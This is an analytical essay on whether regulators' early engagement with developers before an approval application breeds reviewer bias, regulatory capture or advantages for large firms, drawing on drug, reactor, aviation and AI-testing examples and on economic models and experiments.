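# Capture and Incumbent Advantage When Regulators Work Closely With Developers Before an Application

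## How regulators and developers work together before an application

Some products, such as nuclear reactors, aircraft and new medicines, need a government agency's approval before they can be sold or operated. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

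An agency's formal review starts when the developer's application for approval arrives, but by then the two have often been talking for months or years. Pre-application engagement is the meetings, document reviews and advice that pass between them during that time. Agencies mostly encourage it. Critics make two complaints, which people often treat as one. The first is that reviewers who helped shape a product come to want it to succeed. The second is that firms that can afford long engagement gain an advantage over firms that can't.

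### One product, from first meeting to decision

Suppose a small company has a new pill for a rare kidney disease and wants to sell it in the United States. It would deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The deadlines below come from the FDA's meeting guidance (2026).

Before giving the drug to any person, the company asks for a meeting. Its written request lists its questions, ideally no more than ten. The FDA has 21 days to respond and aims to hold the meeting within 60 days of the request, though at this early stage it may decide to answer in writing instead. At least 30 days before the meeting, the company sends a package that summarises its data and plans. FDA staff agree on preliminary answers and send them to the company about two days before the meeting. Sometimes these are clear enough that both sides agree to cancel the meeting. If it goes ahead, an FDA employee chairs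 it and nobody may record it. Within 30 days after the meeting, the FDA issues minutes, the official record of what the two sides agreed and where they differed.

The company then runs its first trials. Suppose they show that the pill lowers the amount of a certain protein in patients' urine. The company drafts a plan for its large final trial, which would measure the same protein over six months, and brings it to its next big meeting with the agency. FDA staff write back that lowering the protein does not prove that patients' kidneys will keep working longer, and that they would want to see kidney function over two years. The company raises more money and redesigns the trial. Particular officials have now told the company what evidence would convince them, and the company has spent heavily based on what they said.

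A last meeting covers what a complete application should contain. The company then files, and a standard review takes about ten months. Even if the company followed the FDA's advice, the agency may still refuse approval because the trial failed or because reviewers found a problem that nobody raised earlier.

### Early contact at four agencies, and for AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, offers developers two main ways to submit documents early. A white paper is a draft on one topic, such as an unusual cooling system. Staff reply with observations, which the developer cannot later cite as approval. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports*, a typical review takes three to four months and 100 to 150 staff hours. On the same page, the NRC tells developers not to submit several options and ask staff to choose, because a regulator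 should not act as a consultant. For a topical report, staff write a safety evaluation, and the later application can rely on its findings. A staff draft, the NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), proposed a review schedule at least six months shorter for developers who completed a full programme of such work. The NRC charges for staff time once discussions become technical.

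An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) much earlier in a product's life than a drug company applies for approval, so it has many of the same conversations after applying rather than before. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lays out seven phases. The manufacturer applies in the first, around the time it briefs officials on the proposed aircraft. The two sides then settle which rules apply to the design and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The manufacturer's own employees do some of the later checking on the FAA's behalf. For unusual aircraft, the FAA's Center for Emerging Concepts and Innovation meets developers before they apply, to work out what the FAA (2021) called a "clear path to compliance". AIN's *Electra Begins FAA Type Certification Process for eSTOL Aircraft* (2021) describes one start-up entering that programme with a newly hired director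 of certification to lead the talks.

The FDA has six types of formal meeting, ranging from help with a novel problem before the first human trial to talks about a stalled development programme. A company can generally have only one of each type of milestone meeting per planned application, unless the drug has a special status such as "breakthrough therapy". The agency agreed to deadlines for these meetings in negotiations over user fees, the payments from drug makers that help to fund its reviews.

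The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers companies what it calls scientific advice before they apply for approval of a medicine. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from 2019, describes the process. A company sends questions about how to design its trials. Two experts, called coordinators, each assemble a team and draft answers. A working party of 24 members turns the drafts into advice, which the EMA's main medicines committee adopts. The advice binds neither the company nor the agency. When the company later applies, the committee appoints two rapporteurs to lead the evaluation, and a rapporteur may have been a coordinator for the same medicine. About two-thirds of the medicines for which companies applied had received advice first.

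For advanced AI models, the nearest counterpart is pre-release access, in which a developer lets outside evaluators test a model before the public can use it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CIO Dive adds that the testing continues after release. The parallel is loose because approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense needs a veto as well as tests, and an agreement to test a model is not a licence to release it. They also note that the regulated product is harder to define in AI than in medicine, where it is a molecule.

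### The case for talking early

The most practical argument for early advice is that mistakes are easier to fix before a trial than after it. Changing what the kidney trial measures means rewriting a plan if the trial hasn't begun, but running another trial, with new patients and two more years, if it has already ended. The EMA told the Ombudsman that good advice also spares patients from taking part in trials that could never have answered the question, and prevents misunderstandings that would take up both sides' time during the evaluation. The NRC also has reason to start early because some new reactor designs raise policy questions that only its commissioners can decide, and staff need time to get those decisions before the formal review of an application begins.

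There is decent evidence that developers arrive with faulty plans. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015) examined 118 applications from 2008 to 2012 whose developers had received the agency's advice. It looked at what each main trial measured, what it compared the drug with, and its statistics. When the developers first asked for advice, 79 of the 118 designs (67%) were not acceptable. Fifty of those 79 developers changed their trials as advised, and 43 of the 50 (86%) won approval. Of the 29 that did not make the changes, 12 (41%) won approval.

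Developers also seem more likely to follow advice when they ask for it early. Those who asked before their main trials followed the advice in 70 of 90 cases (78%), compared with 18 of 28 (64%) for those whose trials were already running. This is roughly what one would expect if late changes are expensive.

### Two charges that need separating

Reviewer commitment is when having advised on or backed a product makes a reviewer reluctant to reject it. The Ombudsman thought this reluctance natural in anyone who has given specific advice, even though the EMA's experts remain free to change their minds. Incumbent advantage is an edge in gaining approval that comes from a firm's size, money or earlier dealings with the regulator rather than from its product's merit.

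Reviewer commitment and incumbent advantage can each occur without the other. Suppose an agency gives every developer free, unlimited advice, and the official who advised on a product also decides on it. Large and small firms get the same help and an equally sympathetic reviewer, so there is reviewer commitment but no incumbent advantage. Now suppose another agency charges for advice by the hour and gives each application to staff who have never met the developer. A large firm pays for eight rounds of comments, while a small one can afford only two. The large firm's application then fits the reviewers' expectations better, even though its product is no better and the reviewers are impartial.

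The EMA charges smaller companies less for advice, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. This remedy helps with the cost, but it doesn't stop an adviser from later evaluating the same medicine. Bringing in fresh reviewers addresses that problem but doesn't lower the cost, and could even raise it where developers pay for the hours that new staff spend learning the design.

Both charges are often called regulatory capture, which is a narrower idea. Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as occurring when a regulated industry, through its "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest towards its own (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A reviewer who defends old advice out of pride does not meet that definition, because this can happen without anyone in the industry trying to influence anyone.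 An hourly fee that happens to hurt small firms does not meet it either, unless larger firms worked to get it or keep it. The public interest is itself hard to identify. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that the agency is supposed to carry out.

### Why a higher approval rate proves little

Suppose that firms which engage early do win approval more often. There are at least three possible reasons:

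- The advice improved their products, or the tests of those products.
- Stronger firms, with better products or more experienced staff, are the ones that choose to engage.
- Reviewers grew lenient towards products that they had helped along.

The figures from Hofer and colleagues are consistent with all three explanations. Developers who followed the advice may have run better trials. They may also have had enough money and confidence in the drug to redo a trial. Or evaluators may have been more lenient with companies that followed the advice. Applications that followed the advice drew about five major objections on average, compared with nearly ten for the rest, but either better trials or more lenient evaluators could explain that difference. Asking for advice seems to have made little difference by itself. Based on the study's totals, about 74% of applications with relevant advice succeeded,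 compared with about 70% of those without it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers of regulation too often treat plausible stories of capture as proven. The same caution applies when agencies cite approval rates as proof that their advice works.

Better evidence would have to separate the effect of regulators' help from the strength of the firms that receive it. When a new programme starts on a fixed date, researchers can do this by comparing similar products from before and after. They can also study results after approval. If reviewers had approved weak products too easily, those products should on average cause more harm in use, or face more recalls, than comparable ones. The most direct test of reviewer commitment would keep the advice the same and change the reviewers, for instance by giving the same application to a second team with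 no earlier contact with the developer. The EMA's records allow a rough version of this test. In about a tenth of its evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had also been a coordinator for that medicine, and researchers could compare those cases with the others. The EMA defends the overlap on the ground that experts in some fields are scarce, so the overlapping cases may involve unusual medicines, and the comparison would need to account for that.

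Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, combined two of these approaches. They studied the breakthrough therapy programme, which Congress created in 2012 to give promising drugs intensive guidance from senior FDA staff. They matched 60 breakthrough drugs with similar drugs from before the programme, and used other drugs from both periods to account for general trends. Late-stage development was 23% shorter under the programme. They detected no rise in reported side effects per user in the first months on the market, but could not rule out a rise of up to about 20%. Final-stage trials shortened most for less experienced firms, the opposite of what we would expect if the programme favoured incumbents.

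This is some of the better evidence available, and it counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers were lenient. But every drug in the sample had won approval, so the study cannot show whether guidance made rejection less likely. The final trials of breakthrough drugs were also less rigorous in design. They were about 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and about 45 percentage points less likely to keep both patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. Chandra and colleagues interpret this mainly as efficiency, since the legal standard for approval had not changed and such designs can suit very sick patients. A sceptic could interpret the same figures as a sign that reviewers asked for less from drugs they had helped guide through development.

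## What theories of capture and approval predict

Theories of regulation can help distinguish sensible flexibility from undue leniency. They state what firms and officials want and what each knows, and so predict what else we should expect to find if one explanation is right.

### Why firms might want regulation

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire their own regulation and get it run mainly for their benefit. American oil refiners, for example, had won import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. Stigler argued that they preferred controls that limited competition because every newcomer to refining would take a share of a cash subsidy. He expected any industry with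 enough political power to try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

Agencies that approve reactors or medicines control entry by design, so on this view established firms have a reason to favor strict approval requirements. But Stigler didn't think the biggest firms always win. He argued that small firms have more influence over political decisions than they do in an unregulated market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

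Later writers have treated Stigler's article as the founding text on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. That seems fair, because Stigler bases a claim about what happens "as a rule" on a handful of industries.

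### How influence could reach a reviewer

Stigler's main examples are quotas, licences and weight limits on trucks, which apply to whole industries. An official who reviews one product, by contrast, may know things about it that nobody higher up knows. Laffont and Tirole modelled this gap in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version 1991). In the model, a monopoly firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't, and relies on an agency that sometimes finds out. If the agency has proof that costs are low, it can pass the proof on or pretend that it found nothing, but it can't invent proof. If Congress doesn't learn that a firm's costs are low, it pays the firm more than it needs to, so the firm would reward the agency for hiding the proof.

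Suppose, for illustration, that the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm. Bribes are illegal, and an official values a good dinner at less than its cash price, so suppose also that the firm must spend $2 to give the official $1 of benefit. The most it can offer is then favours worth $5 million to the official. Congress can block the deal by paying the agency at least that much to hand over proof, or by shrinking the $10 million. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should shrink the stakes by letting the firm keep less of whatever it saves by cutting costs. The firm then has less reason to cut costs, so guarding against capture is expensive even if no official ever takes a favour.

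Laffont and Tirole list several favours besides money: later jobs in the industry, personal friendships, a firm's restraint in criticising the agency, and help for the politicians who oversee it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a firm may prefer job offers to bribes because other officials can see the hires and infer that the firm rewards leniency. They still find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids them depending on what the official reported.

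Early meetings could make it easier or harder for a reviewer to conceal a flaw. A developer may reveal the flaw to one reviewer years before anyone else at the agency sees the data, which gives that reviewer a chance to conceal it. Concealment is harder if several officials attend and keep minutes.

Everyone in Laffont and Tirole's model acts out of calculated self-interest, but *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes influence on officials who want no reward and believe they are serving the public. Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. The evidence for these tendencies is mostly from psychology and economics experiments. People sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. Players labelled "stars" after a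 trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, though the researchers had in effect assigned the label at random. Outside the laboratory, supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on that of the colleagues who stood behind them and could watch them, but only if they often worked the same shifts.

For regulators themselves, Kwak relies more on anecdote. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied. He worked for the bank's regulator, which typically kept a team on site at large institutions.

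Pre-application engagement creates some of the same conditions, because regulators and developers meet for months about a shared technical problem. Kwak expects these pressures to matter most where the issues are complex and the evidence is uncertain, as is the case for many new products. But the pressures don't always favour industry. People who join an environmental agency often see themselves as protectors of the environment, which makes them less inclined to side with the companies they regulate.

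In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, since an official who adopts a bank's view may have found its arguments convincing. The experiments make the mechanism believable but can't show how often it changed a regulator's decision.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to every kind of capture, including Kwak's. A person alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show evidence that the industry intended the shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither a motive nor a benefit to a firm is enough to establish capture.

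Very few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, comes closest in America, but even there they find proof of industry action hard to find. They accept that such a strict test may lead people to miss some real capture.

The breakthrough drugs that Chandra and colleagues studied had less rigorous final trials. A case for capture would have to show both that the public interest called for stricter trials and that companies pressed reviewers into accepting weaker designs. Nobody has established the first, and the study has no evidence of the second.

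Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that raises barriers against newcomers, which was Stigler's concern, from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The distinction matters for early engagement because a lenient reviewer lets more products onto the market, while a costly advice process may keep small firms out. They call capture "weak" when it reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation.

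Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a similar test for AI. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. It isn't capture if companies persuade officials to adopt a good policy, or if officials arrive at a bad one on their own.

They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each participant a table of ways in which companies influence policy, asked whether anything was missing, and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently. These were the channels that came up most often:

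| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research that officials later rely on | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
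| Media capture: influencing journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". Another interviewee suggested that large companies might like the law to require what they already do, since rivals would then have to spend money to catch up. Nobody reported that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes among bank regulators.

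Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The interviews couldn't have settled the question, because participants named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and without an agreed goal it is hard to say that policy has departed from it. The counts show which channels a small group of experts considered important after seeing a list, not how often each channel worked. The interviews were also about policymaking, whereas an evaluator testing a model before release is judging one product. Of the channels in the table, information management probably applies best to such testing, since an outside evaluator can usually see only what the developer lets it see.

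### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

People who suspect capture often point to how well large firms do. Stigler encouraged this by advising researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its actual effects. One objection is that compliance costs can favor large firms even without capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, even if the requirement is good for health.

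*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) raises another objection, using a mathematical model in which the agency gives no firm special treatment but large, established firms still come out ahead.

In the model, a regulator reviews a drug without knowing how dangerous it is. Trial results arrive over time, each reflecting partly the drug's true danger and partly chance, and the regulator revises its estimate as they come in. Approval satisfies patients who have been pressing for a treatment. But if the drug turns out to be harmful, the agency's reputation suffers, and a recall won't repair it. The regulator therefore gains by waiting for more data even when a drug already looks acceptable. It approves only once the estimated danger drops below a threshold, which is strict at first and loosens as the regulator becomes more certain of its estimate.

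Familiar firms gain from this because the regulator is surer about them from the start. In Carpenter's model, the uncertainty left after reviewing a drug for time *t* is

1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*σ*²)

where *v* is the uncertainty at the start of the review and *σ*² is the noisiness of the trial data. The starting uncertainty is the sum of how much drugs vary in general and how little the regulator knows about this particular firm. To illustrate, set the variation among drugs at 1, the uncertainty about a completely unknown firm at 1, and the noise at 1 with time in years. The unknown firm's drug starts at 2. If another firm already has four approved drugs, the uncertainty about that firm has fallen to 0.2, so its new drug starts at 1.2. Putting both numbers into the formula, the unknown firm has to supply four more months of data before the regulator is equally sure about its drug.

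Familiarity can even make up for a mildly bad record. Two drugs might have identical trial results, one from an unknown firm and the other from a familiar firm whose past drugs were slightly more dangerous than average. The familiar firm may still get its approval sooner, because the regulator has a better idea of what to expect from it. Carpenter shows that this happens only if the record isn't too bad and approval comes fairly early in the review.

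Pressure from patients gives firms that reach a market first a separate advantage. Carpenter assumes that people who already have a treatment that works for them stop pressing the agency for another. If a disease affects 1,000 people and the first drug cures 60% of them, approving it helps 600 people. A second drug that cures 90% would help only 360 of the remaining 400, so there is less pressure to approve it quickly even though it is better. (This example leaves out other drugs still in development, which the full model includes.) A large enough improvement would create more pressure for the second drug than for the first. If the first drug had cured only 10%, it would have helped 100 people and the second would help 810. Large firms benefit if they tend to enter new markets earlier, as Carpenter argues they do. They can also survive a delay that might bankrupt a start-up.

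Several statistical studies have found that large firms get faster drug approvals, but this doesn't establish capture, because a neutral regulator could produce the same pattern. Carpenter proposes ways to distinguish capture from a neutral regulator's familiarity with firms. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink or disappear among firms that have previously submitted the same number of products. Firms' safety records should also affect decisions. The head start for early entrants should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture it would depend on how well producers are organised.

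None of this rules out capture, and in the model a firm's political influence increases its early-entry advantage. Incumbent advantage can also do harm without capture, since a start-up can run out of money during those four extra months even if everyone at the agency behaves well. But the remedy is different, because Carpenter warns that shielding an agency from politics won't by itself put small and large firms on an equal footing.

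The model doesn't include meetings before an application, but it suggests a reason to hold them. An unknown firm could use early contact to tell the regulator what the regulator would otherwise learn only from the firm's earlier products. That would fit Chandra and colleagues' finding that final trials shortened most for less experienced firms. But if only large firms can afford the meetings, the gap between how well the regulator knows large and small firms would grow.

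The regulator in Carpenter's model also learns unusually well, because it weighs each new result properly and doesn't let pride affect its judgement. Carpenter acknowledges that the familiarity result may fail if a regulator's first dealings with a firm bias how it interprets everything afterwards. Early advice could plausibly have that effect.

### A reviewer who has given advice

The following example adds that weakness to a simple model of an approval decision. Suppose a reviewer loses *A* by approving a bad product and *R* by rejecting a good one. A reviewer who advised on the product also loses *k* whenever they reject it, perhaps because rejection feels like admitting that the advice was poor. Let *p* be the probability that the product is good.

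Approving has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Rejecting has an expected cost of *pR* + *k*. The reviewer approves when approval is cheaper, which happens when

*p* > (*A* − *k*) / (*A* + *R*)

With *A* = 9 and *R* = 1, a reviewer who gave no advice (*k* = 0) approves a product only if more than 90% sure that it is good. If *k* rises to 1, the threshold falls to 80%. This simplest form of reviewer commitment changes decisions only for products that the reviewer is between 80% and 90% sure are good. The reviewer would approve a product with even odds of being bad only if *k* exceeded 4.

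A small *k* matters even when a bad approval would be disastrous. If *A* is 99, the bar falls only from 99% to 98%, but the chance of a bad product that the reviewer will tolerate doubles, from 1% to 2%. The tolerated risk also doubled when *A* was 9, from 10% to 20%.

Advice can also raise approvals without changing the approval standard. Suppose that, of 100 products, 20 have a 95% chance of being good, 40 have an 85% chance, and 40 have a 50% chance. The table compares their outcomes, assuming the reviewer judges the probabilities correctly.

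| Situation | Bar | Products approved | Bad products among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 90% | 20 | 1 |
| Advice changes only the reviewer (*k* = 1) | 80% | 60 | 7 |
| Advice improves the middle 40 products to 95% | 90% | 60 | 3 |
| Advice leads to perfect trials of the middle 40 | 90% | 54 | 1 |

Approvals triple both when the reviewer becomes committed and when the products get better, but the committed reviewer approves seven bad products, compared with three when the products improve. The last row is closest to what the EMA's scientific advice is supposed to do. The products stay the same, but better trials identify the 34 good ones among the middle 40, so the reviewer can approve those with confidence.

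The extra cost *k* could have other sources, such as friendship with the developer's staff or hope of a job there. But giving advice might also make a reviewer more careful, because someone who helped design a trial could expect more of the blame if the drug later hurt people. That would raise *A* and push the bar back up. The algebra doesn't show which effect is stronger, but experiments on how people treat their own earlier judgements can give some idea.

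## Experiments on auditors' pay and on loyalty to one's own earlier judgement

A company that hires and pays its own auditor can replace that auditor the next year, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Salaried officials don't face that risk, but they may have advised the company on the product they are judging. The best experiment on payment involved real auditors measuring pollution at real factories. Experiments on loyalty to an earlier judgement have mostly used students and paid volunteers making decisions about imaginary companies.

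### Who hires and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories with a high potential to pollute must send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what leaves the plant's drains and boiler chimneys, and reports the readings.

The court that created this system in 1996 included safeguards. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

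Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, they made four changes:

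- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

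Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table shows approximate results calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
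| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, control auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where the backchecks found only 19%. Under the new arrangement, auditors still placed 39% of plants there, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

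The result can't be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new arrangement. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two groups and found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new arrangement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants made the reductions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.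 A few very dirty control plants account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

The experiment can't show what central payment alone would have achieved, because the changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt it would have achieved much. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one whoever paid the fee, and an auditor whom nobody checked could pocket the extra money. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

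A reactor developer can't dismiss its NRC reviewer or shop around for a cheaper one, and the reviewer earns the same salary whatever the decision. Salaried officials like these therefore don't face the main pressure on Gujarat's auditors, even where an agency bills developers for its staff's time. The experiment is more relevant to private evaluators hired by AI companies, and central payment is one possible reform for them.

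The backchecks may be more useful to agencies than the payment rules, because having a second team repeat part of a review could reveal leniency whether it came from money, friendship or pride. But the Gujarat auditors' measurements had a right answer, and another engineer could repeat them ten days later. Two competent reviewers might honestly disagree about whether a six-month drug trial is long enough, so their disagreement would be weaker evidence of bias.

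The project also tested extra government inspections, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Recently retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year, at randomly chosen plants. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no clear fall in pollution. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty. Inspectors whose pay doesn't depend on the factory can find more violations, but the factory may not change much if those findings have few consequences.

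### Bias without a financial stake

A reviewer who has spent months helping a developer might sincerely come to believe that the product is good, unlike an auditor who invents a reading and knows it is false. A bonus for accuracy might not correct that sincere belief. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether working for a client changes what people privately believe.

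In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their responses, judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The auditors had unusual reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

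The other two experiments each used 112 people, mostly young adults from around two universities in Pittsburgh. In groups of four, they played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a fictional company after all reading the same information about it. The agents advised their clients and then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million, which gave them a reason to be impartial in that estimate.

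They didn't manage it. In the second experiment, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the third, every agent received the same flat fee, and the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Both gaps are large, at about 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations.

The agents realised that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

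In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues also varied whether agents earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains, or the chance of future work. In the third, they varied how well agents knew their clients. Neither pay nor familiarity made a statistically clear difference to the private valuations. This is weak evidence that pay and friendship don't matter, because each experiment split 56 agents across six conditions, or about nine in each. Even the closest relationships consisted of a few minutes' chat about things like hobbies and home towns, while Kwak's concern about regulators involved much longer contact.

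The agents had advised their clients before they made their private valuations, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have been trying to stay consistent with that advice. If so, the experiments come closer to testing reviewer commitment than they first appear to, since a reviewer who has advised a developer has also already stated a view.

The flat-fee result is the most relevant to officials because it suggests that bias can survive when nobody gains financially from it. But the agents were hired to help one side get a good price. Officials have a different job, and their early advice often criticises the developer's plans, as when FDA staff in the kidney-drug example told the company that its planned trial measured the wrong thing. An official would probably lean towards the developer less than a hired agent would, though the difference might be smaller at an agency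 that told its staff to help products reach the market. Nobody in the experiments risked punishment for a bad judgement, whereas a reviewer who approves a dangerous drug may have to answer for it.

### Sticking with one's own decision

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for the tendency to keep backing a choice after it has started to go wrong. In the classic experiment, from 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a company's financial officer. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and split another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division about 0.49 standard deviations more than the other students did, and they gave it the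 most when it had done badly.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, registered their plans in advance and repeated this with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, on average.

| Results after the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
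|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again favoured their own choices, by 0.41 standard deviations, but Staw's most striking finding didn't hold up. Participants gave less, rather than more, to divisions that had done badly, and having made the choice mattered no more after bad news than after good news. Those whose own choice had failed gave it $1.4 million more than people who had inherited the same failure, but Dhanda and colleagues don't include that gap among the comparisons they report as significant. In a separate study with 568 participants, Dhanda and colleagues were also unable to reproduce a 2007 experiment in which people had been keener to continue a losing bet if they had made it themselves.

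Other attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have been less successful. In Economics and Business Review (2021), Michał Białek and two co-authors found no effect of personal responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing better. Białek's team left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice. That could matter here, because officials often give written advice with reasons. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

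The published literature as a whole is more favourable to Staw. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues reviewed what makes people escalate their commitment, and researchers have reported the effect in personal, business, political and gambling decisions. But a meta-analysis can inherit the biases of the studies it combines, and journals have often preferred positive results. The replication by Dhanda and colleagues deserves more weight on Staw's particular claim. It is evidence of a modest loyalty to one's own choices, which people can still overcome when the evidence is bad. In the earlier model of a reviewer who has given advice, that would mean a small *k*, which changes decisions only about borderline products.

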